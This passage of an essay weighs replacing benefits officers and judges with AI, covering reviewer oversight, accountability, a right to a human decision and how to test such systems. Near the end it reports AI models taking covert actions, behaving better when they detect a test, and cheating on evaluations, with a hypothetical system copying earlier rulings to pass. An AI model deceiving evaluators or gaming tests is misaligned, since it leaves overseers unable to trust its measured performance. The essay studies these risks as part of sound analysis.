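The benefits office would face the same problem. An officer who works 1,650 hours a year and decides 500 appeals spends a little over three hours on each. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of the system's rulings, which is within the range that Nevada's officials expected, two people can review all 10,000 in a year. The office saves its money by keeping the reviews this short, so the reviewers can't go back through the evidence as an officer would.

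Human reviewers may accept a computer's answer without enough checking, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias, and Calo and Citron cite it as a reason why court review of automated benefits decisions achieved so little. In the self-published preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) adds that deference becomes more reasonable as a system improves. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong with the last 50 rulings has good evidence that the next one is fine, so she will be paying the least attention when a rare mistake arrives.

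The system can also influence an attentive reviewer by choosing which facts to summarise and which options to present. In the terms that *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows from economics, the reviewer keeps formal authority, but whoever controls the information has real authority.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on such reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies could do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a bad system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposed that agencies first produce evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit it for public approval. Newer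 systems that write fluent reasons give reviewers even less cause to look for mistakes than the older ones he had in mind.

Reviewers can make decisions worse as well as better. Suppose they correct 40% of the system's 500 mistakes but also change 1% of its 9,500 correct rulings into wrong ones. They fix 200 decisions and spoil 95, leaving 395 wrong. If they correct only 20% of the mistakes and spoil 3% of the correct rulings, they fix 100 and spoil 285, leaving 685 wrong, which is more than the 500 there would be without reviewers. Because correct rulings far outnumber mistakes, reviewers who wrongly change even a small share of them can do more harm than good.

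The office can measure both rates. It could plant 100 rulings with known mistakes among the real ones and remove them before they reached claimants. If the reviewers found 30, they would be catching roughly 30% of mistakes of that kind. Airports test their staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto luggage scans. An independent panel could also check a random sample of the rulings that reviewers had changed, to see how many had been right before the change.

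The office could also make reviewers less dependent on the system. They could reach their own decisions before seeing its ruling in some appeals, perhaps a random tenth. Doing so in every appeal would use up most of the time the system saves. Or they could see a draft for each side, as Volokh suggested for judges. Both ideas seem promising, but the office should adopt them only if they help reviewers catch more of its planted mistakes.

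### Accountable or only blamed

If the reviewers miss 70% of the mistakes, having their names on the rulings is not enough to make them responsible. Walton explains why with the example of a recruiter who picks candidates from an AI system's ranked list. The system ranks people by how likely they are to become "high performers", as the company's old records define them. The recruiter can override the list, and the company can prove that she approved the result. But she never considered whether the definition was a good one, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody else did either.

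Walton thinks this separates a person we can trace a decision to from a person who exercised judgement. When nobody has exercised judgement, he says, responsibility falls on whoever is least able to refuse it. In the benefits office, that would be one of the two reviewers, not the manager who gave her 5,000 rulings a year to check.

His standard would be too strict if it required the reviewer to have chosen everything the decision depends on. The old officers didn't choose the earnings limit, and we still held them responsible for applying it. It should be enough that somebody chose the limit and we can question them about it. The reviewer then answers only for whether she checked the ruling properly.

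It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for an AI system's rulings only if she has enough time to read the evidence, access to the whole file, and the power to change a ruling without having to give more justification than she would for approving it. If her manager would reprimand her for slowing down and reviewing half as many rulings, the manager should answer for the mistakes she misses by rushing.

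### What the benefits office would have to set up

On this view, the office may not replace its officers yet, because nobody has agreed to answer for the system. Even with a valid statute, the office would need a named director who can suspend the system. The legislature would need the power to dismiss her and to question her about her conduct in the job, even after she leaves it. The office would also need staff who can explain individual rulings and an independent body that can reverse them quickly. It would have to compensate claimants for harm caused by its mistakes without requiring them to prove fault. Having two reviewers sign 10,000 rulings would not meet these requirements.

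Supporters of the Non-Delegable Core would ask for more. Engin and colleagues give an individual welfare decision as an example of what could belong to the core, but leave others to work out exactly where the boundary lies. Appeals that depend on a payslip seem to need little moral judgement, although losing an income can have irreversible effects, such as eviction. A reasonable compromise would be to let the system decide appeals that depend only on records and leave those that require judgement to officers.

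If 3,000 of the 10,000 appeals were of the second kind, the office would need to keep six officers to decide them. Assuming that the error rates stayed the same for both kinds of appeal, the system would make 350 mistakes and the officers 240. The total of 590 is lower than the 800 that the office makes now, but it is 90 more than the system would make alone. Those 90 extra mistakes would result from having a person take part in every decision that calls for judgement, and someone who thinks that the director's accountability is enough would have no reason to accept them.

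## The view that some roles must be held by a human being

Some people would accept those 90 extra mistakes. They think a machine should not hold certain kinds of power over people, even if it makes fewer mistakes than an officer, its stated reasons are the real ones, a legislature has authorized it and a director answers for it. Most of their arguments are about judges and doctors, so it isn't obvious whether they also apply to a benefits officer.

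### Judges who can be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that democracy requires role-reversibility, meaning that those who judge must also be subject to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison for tax evasion could go to prison for the same offence after the same kind of trial. An AI judge is not vulnerable to the process or effects of its own decisions, so they think replacing human judges with AI would violate this ideal.

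In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. He holds that democracy needs it while judges are human, but that AI judges might achieve the same ends in another way. He therefore does not find the role-reversibility objection decisive, although he rejects AI judges because he thinks they can't decide on the basis of reasons.

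Whether he is right depends on what the ends are. One might be restraint, because a judge who could be subject to her own rulings has a reason not to be cruel. A legislature could restrain an AI judge by capping its sentences, and the legislators who chose the caps would be subject to them. Another end might be understanding, because people who could lose their freedom know something about what losing it would mean. If this understanding is meant to ensure that sentences take hardship into account, an independent panel could check whether the AI's sentences do so.

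Equality is harder to secure by other means. Perhaps a defendant should be able to look at the judge and see someone who lives under the same law. That relationship consists of role-reversibility, the fact that the judge could also be judged, so nothing else can provide it. But an AI judge wouldn't obviously make the defendant anyone's inferior, since software isn't a person of higher rank. The greater danger is that the people who control the system would escape its judgment, though the law could require it to judge them too.

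Role-reversibility is also rather weak among human judges. Hong Kong's highest court has long included judges from other common-law countries, who mostly live abroad and will probably never stand trial in Hong Kong. Few people think that this alone wrongs the defendants, although these judges can at least be tried in their home countries. A wealthy judge who hears eviction cases is also very unlikely to face eviction. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply therefore seems mostly right, as long as the system has power over its owners as well as everyone else.

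### Someone who grasps the stakes

Even a correct decision can wrong the person it affects, as Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We owe every person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
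3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-awareness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving such a decision to an AI system therefore denies the person respect, even if human experts would have made the same decision.

Susienka applies this mainly to judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular defendants and patients. Her concern differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, which is about who answers for harm. Even when an insurer correctly refuses a patient life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks the patient deserves to have someone who understands the stakes make the decision and tell her about it.

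We can see the appeal of this view by imagining two judges who impose the same long sentence. One reads the file twice and loses sleep over the decision, while the other checks the football scores as the defendant speaks. Most of us would say the second judge treated the defendant badly, even though the sentence is the same.

However, a judge's indifference is insulting because he could have cared and didn't. Software can't care, so its indifference isn't an insult. If anyone has insulted the defendant, it is the people who assigned her case to software, and their reasons matter. A government shows contempt for the poor if it provides judges for the rich and software for the poor, but it shows something closer to concern if it uses software because it convicts fewer innocent people. Susienka could reply that the defendant still faces the worst day of her life with nobody in authority who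 understands what is happening to her. That is a loss, but it may be a smaller one than a wrongful conviction.

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people statistically, for example by their postcode, when each person deserves "a judgment about my case". This is a good objection to a risk score, but it is less convincing against a language model that has read the claimant's whole file and discusses her evidence.

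Having a person sign the system's decision would not satisfy Susienka, because someone who only reports an output hasn't taken responsibility for it. She also doubts that reviewers would often override the system. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes an account of Nevada's unemployment tool, according to which the agency investigates the discrepancy whenever a referee disagrees with the tool and revises the tool's ruling. This may be a sensible way to improve the tool, but it gives referees a reason not to override it, and a referee who signs to avoid an investigation has not taken moral responsibility for stopping someone's income.

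### What officials and citizens lose

Susienka thinks that people who hand over grave decisions also harm themselves. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence is forced to consider whether the law should be so harsh. Susienka mentions juries that acquit because they reject the law, and people who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Software that applied the Act accurately would have returned people to slavery more efficiently.

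She extends the point to citizens, using the philosopher John Dewey's idea of "effective responsibility". Dewey thought democracy breaks down when people feel their contribution makes no difference. If AI systems work out what citizens want and act on it for them, citizens may stop thinking of their society's decisions as their own.

This argument is strongest for juries and legislatures, where ordinary people or their representatives can reject a bad rule. It also has some force in the benefits office, because an officer who keeps stopping payments to people in hospital may tell her manager that the rule is absurd. The office could preserve part of this safeguard by having staff read a few hundred of the system's rulings each year and report unjust rules to the legislature. However, reading about a hard decision probably affects people less than making it.

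We accept that trainees in teaching hospitals operate at some risk to patients, because otherwise there would be no surgeons later. Making claimants accept more mistakes so that officials can keep their moral judgement in practice is similar, though it may seem unfair. Hospitals keep the risk small by supervising trainees, and the benefits office could supervise its officials in the same way.

### Plato's two doctors

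In Plato's *Laws*, a character describes two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, rush from patient to patient, prescribe by trial and error, and neither listen nor explain. The doctor who treats free people talks with the patient and his friends, learns from them, explains the illness, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should begin with preambles that persuade citizens to follow them.

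In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas compares AI judges to the slave doctor, since a machine-learning system acquires its skill from data and people are expected to accept its results. He uses "the rule of law" in a narrow sense, which requires laws to be public, clear and stable, and officials to follow them. He argues that its main value is respect for people's rational autonomy, their ability to weigh reasons and act on them. He thinks AI judges would show less of this respect because they lack that ability themselves.

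One of his complaints is that machine-learning systems can't properly explain their decisions, but he allows that older programs with readable rules might get round this. Two problems would remain:

- **Answerability:** A human judge commits herself to the law, to making her decisions match it, and to her ruling in this case. She could have refused to make any of these commitments, so litigants can hold her to them. A program can't stand back and ask whether it should support the legal system. Its designers still answer for it, but only in a general way to everyone it affects, and none of them made the decision in your case.
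- **Reciprocity:** Judges and citizens guide their conduct by the same law, and in court they exchange reasons about what it requires. Juries widen this relationship by including citizens with no legal training. Tasioulas thinks that nothing like it is possible with a judge that has no rational autonomy.

He holds that these relationships are valuable in themselves, so someone could value having a judge who stands behind her ruling even if he thinks the ruling is wrong. That seems plausible for a criminal trial, where the state condemns a person as well as punishing him, but less obvious for a decision about whether someone has sent in the right payslips.

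Plato's comparison partly undercuts Tasioulas's argument, because the slave doctor is human. An officer with twenty hearings a day would treat claimants much as the slave doctor treats patients. A current language model could spend an hour answering a claimant's questions in her own language, and would look much more like the free doctor. Tasioulas replies that it is at least possible for human judges to reach the ideal, so people can hope for it. That hope is worth little to a claimant whose officer has ten minutes for her, but it is worth more in the invented office, where each officer can spend just over three hours on an appeal.

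Tasioulas wants institutions to weigh these values against accuracy and cost separately for each proposed use of AI. He does not claim that the values always outweigh the other two.

### The dignity of a judge's office

Replacing judges with AI might also reduce the respect people have for the office. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), distinguish this social dignity from the intrinsic dignity that every human being has. Judges can gain or lose social dignity because it depends on their role, their conduct and how their society regards them, but they keep their intrinsic dignity even when others fail to respect it. In one of their examples, a stranger who spits near a judge on her way to lunch insults her, but he doesn't lower her standing as a judge because he doesn't know she is one.

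Tamez and Symons argue that judges have this standing partly because they weigh evidence and give reasons, so courts that rely on opaque software could lose it. They therefore want AI to support judges' reasoning, not replace it. This is a good reason to be careful about how judges use AI, but a weaker reason to keep human judges. Tamez and Symons accept that a role's loss of dignity might sometimes be a good thing. Scribes lost some of theirs when printing arrived, and that was no reason to ban the printing press. The courts' loss of dignity would matter more if it led people to stop obeying them.

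### The proposed right to a human decision

If these arguments are right, people facing grave decisions may be entitled to have a human make them. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that governments covering most of the world's population, including the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed such a right in AI ethics guidelines. They usually mean that a person with the final say must be able to review important decisions. The best-known legal version is in the EU's data-protection law.

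Susienka supports a right to a human decision and mistakenly cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as another advocate. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines the main arguments for a general right and rejects all of them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his article the same way.

Huq points out that people choose an AI system's purpose, data and design, so every machine decision involves some human judgement. He concludes that a right to a human decision must concern timing, and require a person to exercise judgement after the machine has assessed your case.

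Huq doubts that involving a human would make decisions more accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. The differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and almost doubled in some places. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a tool's predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding it.

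The case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, seems to support a right to human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was refused housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that if everyone could demand such a review, many people whom the system had correctly refused would ask for one too, and some would get their refusals overturned. Wealthier and better-educated people might also be more likely to request one. He would prefer to correct the system for everyone.

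This reply is only partly convincing. A better system would help the next applicant, but Taylor needs somewhere to live now. She may also be the only person who knows that her record is wrong, and Huq accepts that individual reviews could help to diagnose wider problems. Still, her case shows only that someone or something, not necessarily a human, must consider her new evidence and be able to change the result.

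Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision where machines are suitable decision-makers. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards and comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality. He considers machines unsuitable when there is nothing they can usefully measure and predict, or when the decision has a moral element. He thinks many questions settled in trials have a moral element, so he would keep human decision-makers in more places than his criticism of a right to a human decision might suggest.

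Huq's limits depend on what the software can do. He wrote mainly about systems that make predictions, whereas current language models can at least write a reasoned opinion on whether a claimant had good cause to leave her job. If those opinions became good enough, his limits would change. The limits that Susienka and Tasioulas propose would stay the same, because they don't depend on the quality of the output.

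Huq's evidence about accuracy therefore does little to weaken their arguments. He replies to such arguments that wanting a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". But he concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to someone who insists that a legitimate state must let people take part personally in decisions about them, though he doesn't find the claim compelling.

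### People who would prefer a machine

Huq also points out that a human decision can be humiliating. A benefits claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who might be in a hurry or take a dislike to her. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Human decisions can also be arbitrary. Tasioulas reports a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, even though cases were assigned to judges at random.

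Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise using such failings to justify automation. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which these comparisons leave out. This is a fair criticism of anyone who looks only at error rates, but an asylum seeker assigned to the 5% judge doesn't receive much emotional or moral consideration from a human decision-maker either.

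Susienka wouldn't stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for instance because human judges have a history of bias against people like them. This suggests that people should be able to waive a right to a human decision. The right to a jury is somewhat similar in US federal courts, where a defendant can waive it if the prosecution and the judge agree. They must agree because the public also has an interest in jury trials. Similarly, Susienka's worry about what officials and citizens lose would remain even if every claimant preferred an AI.

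### If AI systems gained the missing capacities

Susienka and Tasioulas both rely on claims about what AI systems lack. Tasioulas makes his claim about current technology and the more capable systems that some computer scientists expect, while some philosophers whom Susienka cites think no machine could ever make moral judgements. If a future system did understand what prison is like and could commit itself to the law, much of their case against it would no longer apply.

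Susienka's fallback argument is that even such a system would lack the obligations people have to one another. But many obligations come with a role. A newly qualified doctor acquires duties to patients she has never met, and it is unclear why a machine with the same moral capacities couldn't acquire them too.

It would be hard to tell whether a system had these capacities. A language model can easily write that it understands how painful a decision will be, because it was trained on text by people who wrote such things and meant them. The blind comparison in the benefits office can't settle the question either, because it tests only whether the system's rulings look like an officer's. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to assume that nobody bears the moral weight of the system's decisions, and to ask how much that matters in each role.

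### Which roles the arguments cover

None of these arguments supports keeping humans in every role. If a council issues a fishing licence to anyone who pays the fee and has no recent convictions for poaching, it matters very little whether a person makes the decision.

| Argument | Roles it most clearly reserves for people | Roles it leaves open | Benefits appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-reversibility | Judges who pass sentence, and probably jurors | End-of-life care, routine licensing | An officer should decide, if deciding an appeal counts as judging someone. |
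| Susienka | Sentencing, end-of-life care and other grave decisions about liberty or health | Routine licensing, with the public deciding where to draw the line | An officer should decide when the result could change a claimant's life. |
| Tasioulas | Appeal judges and juries, unless other benefits outweigh the loss | Medicine, which he uses only as a comparison, and routine licensing | Having an officer is valuable, but the office must weigh this against accuracy and cost. |
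| Huq | Decisions with a moral element, including many that juries make and probably end-of-life choices | Predictions used in bail and sentencing, routine licensing | A well-calibrated system may decide where the question needs no moral judgement. |

Under Susienka's argument, officers would hear the benefits appeals in which claimants could lose the most, whereas the compromise gave them the cases requiring judgement. Some of the appeals with the most at stake are simple, since a claimant can lose her home over a dispute about a payslip. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 appeals decide whether a claimant keeps her only income. Four officers could hear them all, but at an error rate of 8% they would get 160 wrong, compared with 100 for the system, and these are the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

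It seems wrong to impose that risk on claimants for the sake of their own dignity. The office could tell each of these 2,000 people both error rates and let them choose whether to have an officer with enough time to hear them properly.

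## Does a matching test record show that the system can do the job?

A claimant choosing between the system and an officer would probably start with their error rates, 5% for the system and 8% for the officer. A real office would have to estimate the system's rate from a test, and the test may differ from the job. Volokh's view relies most heavily on testing, but the other views also depend on it, because a legislature that wants to authorise only competent systems has to find out which ones are competent.

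### Experiments with AI judges

The best-known comparison of AI and human judges began as an experiment on humans. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether an earlier decision supported the lower court's ruling, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

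Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. They got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The model still followed the precedent when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and when they told it outright to consider sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had given the case to 91 law students, who also followed the precedent.

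In a follow-up, Posner and his collaborators gave AI models a more routine case, a dispute over a car accident that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had asked 61 federal judges to decide. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* varied which state's court heard the case, which state's law should apply, and which side was sympathetic, and found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. When asked which state's law applied, the AI models followed the rules every time and made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

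### Is following the law more strictly a success?

Posner doubts that these results show that the models are better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in the lecture. Experienced judges are presumably better than students, so perhaps they have learned when applying a rule strictly would be unjust. He also thinks that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their paper, he and Saran also doubt that there are many cases in which we want the rules applied strictly.

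The experiments only weakly support the idea that the judges were being wise. A judge who is lenient towards likeable defendants treats unlikeable ones more harshly for the same crime, and judges who thought this was just could have said so in their reasons. In the car accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy had any effect, so it doesn't explain why the judges departed from the law, and some of them simply made factual or legal errors.

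But following a rule strictly isn't always accurate either. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) discusses the automated umpires that call balls and strikes in minor league baseball. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even people who dislike the machines accept that the machines are more accurate. Yet a pitch that barely clips the bottom of the strike zone is arguably a strike under the written rule. Human umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect, so a machine that followed the rule book exactly would surprise them.

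For the benefits office, the answer depends on what the law requires. If the earnings limit is £400, an officer who overlooks an extra £5 for a pleasant claimant is treating the next claimant unfairly, and the system's strictness is an improvement. But deciding whether someone had "good cause" to leave her job requires judgement, and a system that accepts only the causes listed in earlier rulings does this badly. Posner and Saran conclude that whether their model was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about the purpose of judges.

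The same difficulty affects studies that report a single accuracy score. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude chose in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence, with those of 123 retired judges. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study used the judges' average as the benchmark, and the models came closer to it than the judges did. If three judges give four, six and eight years, a program that always answers six gets a perfect score, while two of the judges are off by two years. The study's result is good evidence that the models were consistent, but if the judges as a group are too harsh, the model closest to their average is too harsh as well.

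### Good answers and good decisions

In another blind comparison, 16 US law professors judged answers to students' questions about contract law and preferred those written by AI to those written by other professors. They made nearly 3,000 comparisons (Stanford University, 2026). They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers (Salinas et al., 2026). This shows behavioural equivalence or better on that task. But the students weren't opponents trying to win, and nobody lost an income because of an answer.

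Readers without the right expertise can also mistake a professional style for a sound decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the exam for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The best drafts looked enough like real judgments that non-experts might have thought a professional wrote them, but the models averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but the panel should still be made up of people with the relevant expertise.

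*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to interpret the same legal text very differently. A test that includes each question only once, in one format, can't detect this fault, even if experts grade the answers.

### How easily can a better advocate win?

A judge has to listen to two opposing sides, and most tests leave this out. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested it directly in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. To give both sides a hearing, a judge must be willing to change her mind, but she must decide the case on its merits rather than always agree with the better lawyer.

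Suttle and Lillis took 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The AI judges were 20 set-ups made from models of various sizes with more or less time to reason, including three of the four advocate models. In each of 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if skill made no difference.

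The judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates was how far their results departed from an even split. If the two advocates met *n* times and won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the trials, the score was |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials, the score would be 0.25, or 25 percentage points above an even split.

Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

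The order of the arguments mattered too. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates with the order of the parties reversed, and between 11% and 58% of the decisions changed. The 58% is a serious fault, but the 11% may be little more than ordinary inconsistency, because the model that produced it also varied its answer in roughly one run in ten when it saw no arguments.

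That figure came from a small model, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had looked like the judge least swayed by skilful advocates. After deciding a case without any arguments, it changed its decision 82% of the time when it was then given only an argument for the other side. It seems to have scored low on persuadability because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. Some of the larger models rarely changed their decisions in this test, so they probably were forming their own views. An office that looked only at the persuadability score might have chosen the worst judge because it appeared to be the most independent.

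Nobody has run this experiment on human judges, so these results don't show that AI judges are easier to persuade than human ones. People pay for good lawyers because they think better advocacy improves their chances with human judges. Two law graduates who compared pairs of the arguments agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 pairs, so it isn't clear which advocate should have won. The cases were also hard, and a good argument should make less difference to an appeal that depends on a payslip.

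Still, Suttle (2026) is right in *Judge Dread?* to worry about people who can't afford a good advocate. In the benefits office, a claimant might write her own letter while the department uses a strong model to write its reply. The danger is greatest in the 3,000 or so appeals that call for judgement, and a test that used neutral summaries of the facts would not detect it.

### A comparison with real patients

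Medicine can provide better evidence because patients' health often shows later which decisions were wrong. In MASAI, a Swedish trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, researchers randomly divided more than 100,000 women who came for breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which was the normal practice. In the other, an AI system rated each scan's risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

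The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear scan but before the next one is due. The final rates, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was worse, and it wasn't.

This is much stronger evidence than a blind comparison of written answers. However, the system took over only the decision about which scans needed a second reader. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that the system could work without one. The benefits office would also struggle to copy the method, because it has no equivalent of an interval cancer. A claimant who wrongly loses her appeal may give up, and her case will then look the same in the records as a correct refusal.

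### Rare cases and the rule of three

Suppose the office tests the system on 300 past appeals and finds some ordinary mistakes, but none as serious as wrongly taking away a claimant's only income. How many serious errors might the system still make in a year?

If the true rate were 1%, each appeal would have a 99% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance that all 300 would be free of it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean test therefore gives the office reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, but it doesn't support a stronger claim. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by which the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no errors. With 10,000 appeals a year, a rate of 1% means 100 serious errors.

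The real number of serious errors could be zero, and if the officers make 150 a year, even 100 would be an improvement. But the office can't claim an improvement without knowing the officers' figure. To lower the limit to ten a year, it would need about 3,000 test appeals without a serious error.

The calculation also assumes that the test appeals are a random sample of the ones the system will handle. Rare kinds of case may not appear in the sample at all. If one appeal in 1,000 involves, say, a claimant whose employer went bankrupt and paid her six months late, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such appeal, though the system would handle about ten a year. If the law changes next spring, none of the past appeals will test the new rule.

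An unusual case can baffle an officer too, but she may notice her confusion and ask a colleague. The office could test whether the system does something similar by giving it appeals with a crucial document missing and counting how often it requests the document before ruling.

### People adapt to whoever decides

A test on past appeals uses letters that claimants wrote to human officers. Once the system takes over, claimants, their advisers and the department will learn what works on it. For example, one judge in Suttle and Lillis's study, a small model from Mistral, sided with the party it read about first only 35% of the time in the order test. A department that discovered this would make sure its argument came second.

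Officers can be tricked too, but a trick that works on the system works in every appeal, which is why Volokh worried about hidden flaws. The test record therefore becomes less reliable as people learn such tricks, even if the software never changes.

### Systems that detect a test

Some models can tell when they are probably being tested, and this can change what they do. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Extra training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore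 disappear in ordinary use.

The problem has since made some tests hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which reports how the company tested the model, says that Apollo chose not to give a formal assessment. Apollo's early tests had found no egregious misconduct, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

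These tests are designed to provoke misconduct in artificial situations, and nobody has shown that a system would decide benefits appeals differently because it detected a test. The office can also easily guard against this by running the system on real appeals as they arrive, without giving it any sign of whether its rulings will count.

### What counts as a pass?

A system can also get the right answer by cheating. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, reported in June 2026 that its score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider the resulting figures robust.

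Suppose the system gets 270 of the 300 test appeals right by examining the evidence and 15 wrong. In the other 15, it finds the officer's original ruling in the database and copies it, and the ruling happens to be correct.

| Treatment of the 15 copied rulings | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as correct | 15 wrong out of 300 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 15 wrong out of 285 | 5.3% |
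| Count them as wrong | 30 wrong out of 300 | 10% |

The officers' rate is 8%, so the system does better than they do under the first two treatments and worse under the third. None of the three is obviously right, because a new appeal has no earlier ruling to copy, and nobody knows how the system would have decided those 15 without the earlier rulings. The office should remove the old rulings and run the 15 again. It won't know to do this if it sees only the vendor's final score.

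### One decider, one mistake

Even a perfectly measured error rate doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose that 300 of the office's 10,000 claimants are paid every four weeks. Once a year they receive two wages in one calendar month, and the system treats their earnings as having doubled. It wrongly decides all 300 of their appeals and makes 200 mistakes in the other 9,700. Its 500 errors are well below the officers' 800, but nobody in that group can get a correct decision.

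Suppose that two of the 20 officers make the same mistake about four-weekly pay. They decide about a tenth of the appeals, so about 30 of the 300 claimants get a wrong decision. The other 18 officers handle it correctly, so colleagues, advisers and claimants will see similar cases with different results and start asking why. The officers' disagreement looks like a defect in an experiment on consistency, but it helps people find the mistake. The system gives all 300 claimants the same wrong answer, and its consistency may even reassure them that the answer is right.

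The office would probably notice this mistake if it sorted the test errors by type of claimant, because a random test of 300 appeals would include about nine from the group, and all nine decisions would be wrong. It would not notice the mistake from the overall score alone. A mistake that affected only 30 claimants a year would be harder to find, because there would be about a 40% chance that the test included none of them.

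Engineers can correct the mistake for everyone at once, but only after somebody discovers it, which is less likely when a single system decides every appeal. Adding a second, independently written system, much as Volokh suggested for juries, would restore some of the lost protection if a person reviewed the appeals on which the two disagreed. It would not help if both systems had learned the same mistake.

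### Evidence that would settle the question

The office could start by running the system alongside the officers for a year. Independent reviewers, chosen by neither the office's management nor the vendor, would settle disagreements without knowing which ruling was the system's. About 1,000 appeals would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, and 10,000 would also allow a breakdown by type of claimant.

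They should also check some appeals on which the system and the officer agreed. If the system's errors were independent of the officers', only about 40 of those 8,780 decisions would be wrong, so a random sample of 300 should contain one or two mistakes. Finding ten would mean that the system had learned to repeat the officers' mistakes, and that both error rates were higher than anyone thought.

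The reviewers need a standard, but appeals that call for judgement may have no agreed right answer. Hasday suggests measuring how well an AI judge's decisions match those of human judges hearing appeals from lower courts. The office could similarly compare the system's decisions with those of a panel of senior tribunal judges. The standard would include any mistakes the panel makes, but it would at least compare the system with the people whose job is to correct officers.

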